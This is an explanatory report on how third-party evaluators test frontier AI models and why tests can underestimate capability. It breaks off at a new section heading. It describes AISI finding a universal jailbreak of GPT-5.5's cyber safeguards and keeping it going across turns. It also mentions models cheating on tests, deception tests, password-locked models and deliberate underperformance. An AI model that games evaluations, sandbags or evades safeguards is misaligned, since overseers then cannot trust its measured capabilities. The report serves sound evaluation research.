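# Keeping Third-Party AI Evaluators Competent as Models Advance

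## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and what must they be good at?

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models they neither develop nor buy. They include nonprofits, companies and parts of government. They try to find out what the most advanced models can do, especially in areas where a capable model could do great harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research with little human involvement. Much of their work is predeployment evaluation, testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers run such tests too, but they have products to sell, so governments and the public have reason to want a second opinion.

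That second opinion has become harder to give. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit and one of the leading evaluators, published its results on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and said that it considered none of its figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR's main test expresses ability as a length of task, and the result for this model ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts at cheating. METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. It relied little on its own measurements, which are what an outside evaluator is supposed to add.

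### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task on a computer over many steps. It has mostly measured how much these agents can do on their own, from small code edits to whole research projects. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, which go back to GPT-4 and an early Claude model in March 2023. Most involved the developer, but METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without help from any company. It relies mainly on donations for funding and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

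Apollo Research studies a different risk, that a model deceives the people testing it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release, then checked whether the model still answered correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with a wider remit. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous action, the strength of safeguards and effects on society as areas of evaluation. The paper predates the institute's change of name from "AI Safety Institute" in February 2025. A state body can also draw on knowledge of national-security threats that private testers lack. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department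 and focuses on risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names both as partners.

Some evaluators are smaller and more specialised. SecureBio wrote a virology test that OpenAI counts among its outside evaluations. EquiStamp builds custom tests for clients. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that one client asked EquiStamp for a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, estimated that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

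Developers are the most visible users of evaluators' results. They report a model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 judges the risk from automated AI research to be low and adds that METR's testing produced consistent findings. That agreement is weaker support than it first appears, because the two judgements share much of their evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends, supplemented by a small number of its own tests. Developers also mention evaluators to customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a second outside tester, Frontier Design, near the top.

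Governments use evaluations to anticipate AI developments, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. The public gets the published summaries, but METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. In its early account, AISI thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

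### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's main test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure step by step.

Evaluators start preparing tasks long before they receive the model. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as fast as they can under roughly the conditions the model will face. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The result is a human baseline, a measurement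 of how long skilled people take, or how well they do, on the same task. Without baselines, nobody could translate "solved 60% of the tasks" into a level of skill. These baselines have a known bias because the people METR hires are new to each task. A "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and probably less for someone who already knows the project.

AISI prepares even more in advance, writing down its methods, scoring rules and a draft report before it gets the model so that it does not have to work them out under a deadline.

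Then the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's software send requests to it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and evaluated it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Because unreleased models are commercial secrets, METR's confidentiality rules (METR, 2026) allow only the researchers directly involved to know whose model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

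A model on its own only produces text. To work on a task it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions. METR picks one by trying the model on a small development set of tasks and fixing failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a command in a format the software does not recognise. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's techniques also include rewording the instructions, adjusting the settings that control how varied the answers are, training the model further on the subject, and getting past its safeguards. The tasks that count towards the result are not used at this stage, because tuning the harness on them would make the model look more capable than it is.

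METR then launches six independent attempts at each test task, about 1,000 in all. Each attempt has a time limit and a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. (A token is a word or part of one, and the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computing used.) The attempts should finish in about a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

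A program scores each run. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects differences between tasks more than chance on each task. For open-ended answers that a simple check can't score, AISI has used a second language model as the marker, with a rubric from subject experts, and calibrated its marks against those of human experts.

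Before trusting the scores, METR reviews the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. It looks for cheating, which means gaining credit by exploiting a test's flaws or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide the final scores. METR also checks whether the token budget was large enough, because a model that runs out of tokens partway through a task can't show its full ability.

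The last step is the report. METR drafted the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. A time horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. AISI's early plan allowed about the same for its lightest, automated tier of testing, and several weeks for the deepest tier, in which human experts probe the model at length. Ten business days is therefore enough for one pass, but leaves little time to build a new task or try a second harness if the results look odd.

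### What a result can support

A set of evaluation runs can support one conclusion well and another poorly. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each.

To test whether a model can do something when someone seriously tries to make it, an evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably bring. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed actions may let it finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. An evaluator who used only the simpler harness would wrongly report that the model lacked the ability. If scores are still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can use, the report should describe the result as a lower bound.

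Showing that one model is better than another takes almost the opposite approach. Evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. They also use the same harness, or a small set of harnesses chosen at the start, because differences in software might otherwise explain the gap between models. For example, when METR enlarged the task suite for its time horizons and moved to new evaluation software, it retested models under the new setup to keep the figures comparable. A shared harness may suit some models badly and understate their abilities, so a fair ranking can be a poor guide to the most that any model on it can do.

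Evaluators have to attack safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, to test claims about them. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, they found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from one turn of the conversation to the next, even after the safeguards had blocked an attempt. If AISI had tried only simple prompts, it could have shown only that the safeguards resist those. Evaluators can also make safeguards look weaker than they are by using an attack that costs far more than any real adversary would spend.

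OpenAI's advice deserves some suspicion because its own models are being tested. It asks evaluators to run them, as a minimum, in Codex, its own product. This is hardly self-serving in tests of dangerous capability, since a better harness makes the model look more dangerous. But it could be self-serving in comparisons between companies, where OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for testing coding agents. A harness built by one competitor may well favour that competitor's models.

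### Four abilities

An evaluator can follow every step above and still get the wrong answer. Its accuracy depends first on how well it draws out a model's performance. AISI admitted in its early account that it had a long way to go before it could claim results close to the ceiling that a well-motivated user might reach. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded user could draw out of it.

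The tasks also have to be hard enough, because when a model passes nearly all of them, the results show only a minimum for its ability. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

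Evaluators then have to judge the results, which takes more than catching cheating. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. Reviewers need to know research well to notice such mistakes, and the subtler the mistakes get, the better they need to know it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's end-of-year capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

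All of this requires access to the model and people who know how to test it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share one capped connection with other testers. AI companies want to hire the people who can do this work.

The developer starts out knowing more about its model than an outside evaluator does, and is better equipped to test it. It trained the model and knows what the training rewarded, and its staff may have used the model for months before an outsider sees it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could give METR scores on 212 benchmarks. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run some experiments. For this reason, when OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked third parties to review its experiments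 instead of repeating them. The outsider's knowledge also becomes outdated. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on November 9. By the release date, METR was referring readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

Evaluators have one advantage over developers because they can see inside several companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk report summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). Such access helps an evaluator recognise when one company's model, or the company's account of it, is unusual compared with the others, but it helps much less when the same tests have become too easy for all the models.

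## Why can a test miss what a model can do?

A model fails a test either because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator failed to elicit it, and the score alone can't show which. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that safety plans built on evaluations tend to assume the model lacks the ability. If evaluators can't get a model to do the test tasks, the developer concludes that it probably has no dangerous abilities. The larger the elicitation gap, the less reliable that conclusion is. Most causes of the gap lie in how the evaluator set up the test.

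### What holds a score down

The simplest cause is poor instructions. A model that usually chats with people may act as if a user is present when there is none. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 ended many runs with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering to save its changes to the code. This probably had little effect on its results. Results suffer more when a model waits for an approval that never comes, leaves part of the job to a human, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused. METR listed all three problems in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation. To fix such problems, an evaluator has to read the transcripts of failed runs, add missing information to the instructions (such as that nobody will reply, or how many tokens remain), and try different wordings on practice tasks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation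 experiments* also lists prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or split a task into parts.

Harnesses have more parts that can go wrong. A model may understand a task but be unable to act on it without a suitable tool. Memory matters on long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the record of its work eventually exceeds that limit. A crude harness then deletes the oldest steps, while a better one uses compaction, which shortens the record but keeps what the task still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. But a summary that is too short loses important information, and one that is too long still fills up the model's memory. Retries matter because a small fault, such as a request that times out, can end a run, and a long run has many chances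 for one to occur.

To close this part of the gap, an evaluator has to supply the tools, repair the faults and try more than one harness. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compared eight models in four harnesses and found that no harness was best for all of them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which changing the harness moved one model's score by tens of percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new harness can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. An evaluator worried about one ability, such as writing a working exploit, could therefore miss it by using a harness that looks fine on average. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers who keep their harness private check it by running the same model in the most powerful relevant open-source harness and comparing the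 results. Outside evaluators could use the same check.

A token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. UK AISI warns that a failure on such a task may mean only that the budget was too small. Its cyber range The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it on less than 30 million tokens. Evaluators can address this by raising the budget until the score stops rising, but that can get expensive. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, scores rose with the amount of computing used and did not plateau.

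METR uses existing runs to check whether a bigger token budget is worth trying. It counts every run still going at a given number of tokens as a failure, then looks at whether the score levels off as that number grows. For Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the score had not clearly levelled off, so METR quadrupled the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. A budget that is ample for METR's software tasks can still be far too small for a cyber range, so evaluators need to repeat the check for each kind of task.

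A test score can understate what a model can do because it is usually an average across attempts, while someone who can try again needs to succeed only once. Evaluators can either run as many attempts as a real user could make or calculate the chance that at least one of those attempts would succeed.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that declines to discuss pathogens scores zero on a test about pathogens, whatever it knows. METR's guidelines treat refusals as superficial because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. An evaluator can reword the request or bypass the safeguards, but the cleanest solution is to test a version of the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer can supply. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol along with the final version. Evaluators who can't get such a version should at least report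 how many attempts ended in a refusal, as OpenAI recommends, so that readers don't mistake refusals for inability.

The last cause is that the evaluator hasn't fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on examples of a particular kind of task. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can do this, but an evaluator who can only send requests through an API often can't. Researchers have studied how much this matters by hiding abilities on purpose. They train a "password-locked" model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the hidden ability without the password. According to the summary of results in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovers it.

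*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several techniques on such models, and fine-tuning worked best. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers hid a code-writing ability with circuit breaking, a tougher method, only fine-tuning recovered it. An evaluator using only prompts would have concluded that the model could not do the task. The researchers hid these abilities deliberately, and abilities that stay hidden for ordinary reasons may be easier or harder to recover. Still, an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs permission to fine-tune the model, or a developer willing to do it on request. The training examples should resemble the test tasks without duplicating them, because training on duplicates may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing an existing one.

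### What repeated attempts change

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system, and each attempt costs $40. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A success takes 20 attempts on average, so its expected cost is $800. A criminal who expects to earn $50,000 from a break-in would find this model worth using, even though it fails 19 times out of 20. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

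Now suppose that an evaluator who does not know the true rate makes 30 attempts and sees no success. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of 30 straight failures to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

If the true rate is 9.5%, a user who spent $2,000 on 50 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success, even though the evaluator spent $1,200 and recorded a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But the model in the first example, with its 5% rate, would also fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time.

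| Failures in a row | Cost at $40 each | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $240 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | $1,200 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | $4,000 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | $12,000 | 1.0% | 39% |

METR's six attempts per task are enough to fit one curve to many tasks, but six failures on a specific dangerous task would be very weak evidence that a model can't do it.

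These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. An average over many tasks can be badly misleading here, because a model may solve some tasks every time and others never, as GPT-5 did. For example, a model could score 5% on 100 tasks by always solving five and never solving the other 95. Twenty attempts at one of those 95 would all fail, even though the calculation gives a 64% chance of at least one success. To estimate a model's chance of solving a particular task, an evaluator has to repeat that task.

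Attempts also share a setup. If a bug in the harness makes success impossible, 3,000 failures are no more informative about the model than 30. The 9.5% limit accounts for chance but not for poor elicitation, so it applies only to the model in that harness, with those instructions and that budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration if it omits how the tester elicited them. Attempts may not be independent outside the test either, because an attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt, and a defender who notices the first attempt can block the rest.

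The other assumption is that the user can recognise success. This is easy with an exploit, which either opens the machine or doesn't. Someone with 20 different recipes for a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of them works. If checking costs another $100 per attempt, the expected cost per success rises from $800 to $140 ÷ 0.05 = $2,800. A user who can't check at all gains little from making 20 attempts instead of one.

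### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines set out a procedure for elicitation. It is meant to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first.

The evaluator starts with basics such as some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and the best available harness, which gives the model room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. The model then attempts a set of development tasks. The evaluator reads the transcripts and sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

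Spurious failures have little to do with a model's ability. They happen when, for example, the harness cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer. METR also counts a bad habit as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and the model keeps making it in the same direction, such as always assuming that a task is easier than it is. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a change that helps on one task may hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause errors on other tasks.

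The evaluator has to fix every spurious failure and make a serious attempt to fix the others, by training the model or improving the harness. This continues until the evaluator has addressed all the major types of failure, or has addressed the top five and finds that new types keep appearing. The model attempts the test tasks only after this work is done. Real failures on those tasks still count as failures. If a spurious failure occurs, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success, since a determined user would fix the same fault.

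An outside reviewer can check much of this from the transcripts. Each failed run should come with a summary of what went wrong, and the evaluator needs a good reason for leaving the failure in place. Perhaps it never appeared during development, or the evaluator tried to fix it and couldn't. Some patterns should also raise suspicion:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which points to poor elicitation.
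- Its scores on the same task vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The task may be ambiguous, or something may be crashing.
- It does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, so the evaluator may have tuned the harness too closely to the practice material.
- The total score drops after the evaluator excludes or reruns "broken" attempts. METR regards this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

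METR also wants evaluators to try the whole procedure on a familiar model, and suggests testing it on a password-locked one. At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team tries to find one.

The scheme is weakest at separating spurious failures from real ones. METR's "real" category includes cases where better tools would help but would take a lot of work to find or build. So a failure can count as real because the evaluator didn't know how to fix it, and a reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would agree. METR acknowledged in 2024 that the scheme was tentative, and that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it described.

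Nothing has fully replaced the guidelines, and METR still follows their outline in its time horizon tests. AISI's protocol adds a baseline, a pilot study and a record of techniques that did not help, so that colleagues don't try them again. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of the most powerful models, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to using state-of-the-art elicitation techniques and at least matching the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

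There is still little official guidance on testing agents. NIST, the American standards agency, sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but the draft deals with automated benchmarks. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover problems specific to agent tests, such as harness design. It refers readers instead to other works, including METR's example protocol and the NIST draft.

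### When a failure to elicit is good evidence

No procedure can show that an evaluator has tried everything. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets a more achievable standard. The evaluator's team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team is at least as capable as those people and still can't get the model to do something dangerous, those people probably can't either. The team doesn't have to find the model's true limit. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists put together.

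An evaluator's attempts have to be compared with those of everyone who might misuse the model, because those people's attempts add up. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. If 10,000 people each try once, about ten will succeed. An evaluator who makes 30 attempts has a 97% chance of never seeing the dangerous behavior.

How much a failed test shows also depends on who the attackers are. A small nonprofit with ten days of access might stand in for a few amateurs, but hardly for a state's intelligence service with its own engineers and months to work. The same failed test would support a much weaker claim about the intelligence service, so evaluators need to say which attackers they have in mind. One developer promises in its safety framework to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety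 Frameworks* (2025) gave this part of the framework 75%, and noted that it could include more detail about the resources attackers are assumed to have.

Redwood's argument works best while conditions stay the same, but they often change after a model's release, when someone publishes a better harness or fine-tuning method. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, evaluators can repeat their tests as methods improve, and the developer can restrict access if the results become more worrying. But someone has to run those repeat tests, and METR says it can't promise to cover even every notable new release.

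Publishing the weights removes this safeguard, because anyone can copy and retrain the model and nobody can recall the copies. To rule out a danger for good, evaluators would have to match everything the machine-learning community might later invent, and Redwood thinks developers probably can't assemble such a team. Evaluators can read newly published methods as soon as a lone terrorist can, so they may still be the first to discover that a model has become dangerous, but by then it is too late to withdraw it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers of open-weight models do their elicitation testing before release, and that all developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

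The comparison with human attackers does not help if the worry is what a model might do on its own. The evaluator then needs a stand-in, a version of the model prompted or trained to show at least as much dangerous ability as the original might show in use. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can show that a stand-in meets this standard. They think it may be possible to show this for human misuse, especially if evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. For autonomous action, evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit, and it is unclear how they could know that they had.

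Redwood is more optimistic about fine-tuning but describes several ways it could fail. Good demonstrations are expensive, so evaluators may not have enough of them. Human demonstrations may also be worse than the model's own approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training a model to imitate those experts might make it worse at the tasks. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is harder to detect than any of these failures.

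### Do newer models widen the gap?

Evaluators develop their methods on models that already exist. METR originally built Triframe, one of its two standard harnesses, for OpenAI's o1-preview. Before each step in Triframe, copies of the model suggest several actions and other copies rate them. In the other harness, ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so an evaluator who used only one harness would have underestimated one of the models. Token budgets also go out of date, because the longer a model can keep working, the more an old limit can lower its score.

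The developer is the first to learn what a new model needs to perform well. It can share that knowledge, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such help, evaluators are likely to test a model least effectively just before its release, when their results matter most.

On the other hand, stronger models may need less help from a harness, because they may be able to keep track of the plan and catch their own mistakes without it. METR found some support for this in February 2026, when it compared its own general harnesses with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. It recalculated the results many times on randomly redrawn samples of the data. Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of these recalculations, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR noted that people mostly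 use the companies' harnesses interactively, checking the work as it goes, while its own tests run without human input.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 58 chains of coding tasks, comparing three fuller harnesses with a minimal one. The fuller harness was clearly worse in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in none. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that coding scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. That comparison is a bit loose because it groups two newer models and includes fewer harnesses for them.

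Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on general assistant tasks. Contrary to Starace's advance prediction, the stronger models did not depend less on the harness. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained more from harnesses with a separate planning stage than Anthropic's smaller models did. This result calls for caution because Starace left the models' reasoning modes off, so the planning stage may have replaced thinking they would normally have done, and because the simplest harness had different web tools from the other two. But *It's Not the Capability* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 432 runs, in which a leading chat model did best in a light harness and a leading reasoning model did best in a strict one.

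So an evaluator can't reliably guess from a model's strength which harness will suit it. The simplest sensible approach is probably to try both a plain loop and the developer's own harness on the development tasks for every new model. Even if the plain loop always scores higher, that rules out only one cause of the gap, because a model that doesn't need a special harness can still refuse a task or run out of tokens halfway through.

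## How often have tests underestimated models?

Nobody knows what share of evaluations have underestimated a model. To find out, someone would have to retest the models from a random sample of published results with more effort, and nobody appears to have done so. The available evidence is a collection of cases that people tend to call "underestimation", even though different things went wrong in them.

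In cases of under-elicitation, the original test measured the model badly, and the same model does better with a larger budget or a better harness that was already available. In cases of later improvement, the result was right at the time but went out of date because someone built a new harness or trained the model further. Sometimes a model in use does something that earlier tests had not led people to expect. The testers may have missed an ability, or they may have known about it but never checked whether the model would use it unasked.

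### The same model with more effort

AISI has measured under-elicitation most systematically, by running the same models with several token budgets. In the best-known result, which OpenAI cites in its playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase in the steps completed by the model that gained most, not a 59-point rise in the chance of a successful attack. AISI scores its range The Last Ones by the average number of steps a model completes out of 32, as in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, and a 59% gain would bring a model to that level from about 10. Opus 4.6 never finished the range, so an evaluator who checked only whether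 it could take over the whole network would have recorded a failure at either budget.

Models have solved some shorter cyber tasks only when given more tokens. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each ran some of their private tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI also found that models from before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens, so tests with small budgets probably underestimated those models less than they do newer ones. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

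In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the comparison to other fields. The table shows its results alongside those above and METR's check on its own software tasks.

| Test | Change in token budget | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | 10 million to 100 million | Up to 59% better |
| AISI's shorter cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
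| AISI's shorter cyber tasks, strongest models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
| Two public software benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | About 25% better |
| Humanity's Last Exam (maths and academic questions) | 1 million to as much as 5 million | About 22% better |
| HealthBench (health questions) | Up to and beyond the usual budget | No gain beyond the usual budget |
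| METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 8 million to 32 million | Time horizon barely changed |

AISI's time horizons in the table are for an 80% chance of success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The 14-hour figure is the least reliable. As of May 2026, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and AISI said then that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The sevenfold increase shows that the cap greatly lowered the measured time horizon, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

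The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a time horizon that doubled every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one. A government that planned around the slower trend would overestimate how much time it had to prepare.

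AISI set its cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, and it told readers that this understated what the newest models could do.

Changing the harness has produced one of the largest jumps on record and also some clear null results. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges, but OpenAI presented the difference in a chart without discussing its size, so the case is better evidence that the harness mattered than of how much it mattered.

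The large jump came from CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to reproduce some of the results. The team that runs it first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using CORE-Agent, a harness it had built to test every model in the same way. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked and got 78%. It then found that its automatic scoring had wrongly failed the model on eight tasks, and that a ninth task was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. Fixing these errors raised the score to 95%. Changing the harness therefore accounts for 36 points of the 53-point rise, and correcting faulty tasks and scoring accounts for the other 17.

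The scoring errors were much less apparent when CORE-Bench was new and the best agents scored around 20%. Many were discovered only once a model could solve tasks in valid ways the team had not foreseen. A benchmark can therefore become less accurate as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's by almost 10 points.

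The first Opus 4.5 score counts as under-elicitation because Claude Code was already available when the team ran that test. METR had tried Claude Code as early as April 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses. It also saw none with Claude Opus 4, or with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026 it found no significant gain for Opus 4.5, even though that model's CORE-Bench score had nearly doubled.

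Opus 4.5 gained a lot from Claude Code on CORE-Bench but nothing on METR's tasks. The CORE-Bench team had two guesses about the gain. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have begun to hold stronger ones back. METR's result fits the second guess better, since tuning for Claude Code should have helped on METR's tasks too. If that is right, the jump reflects CORE-Agent's limits as much as Opus 4.5's ability. METR's null result also has limits. METR thought that small changes to the two companies' harnesses might bring moderate gains. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might suit Codex better. METR doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would mean the test had substantially underestimated what the model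 could do.

Evaluators sometimes say they probably under-elicited a model without measuring by how much. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it noted that it had tested the model only briefly and with simple harnesses, and that more elicitation would probably improve the results. The warning was useful, but readers could not tell from it whether the true figure was 10% higher or three times as high.

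### Improvements that came after the test

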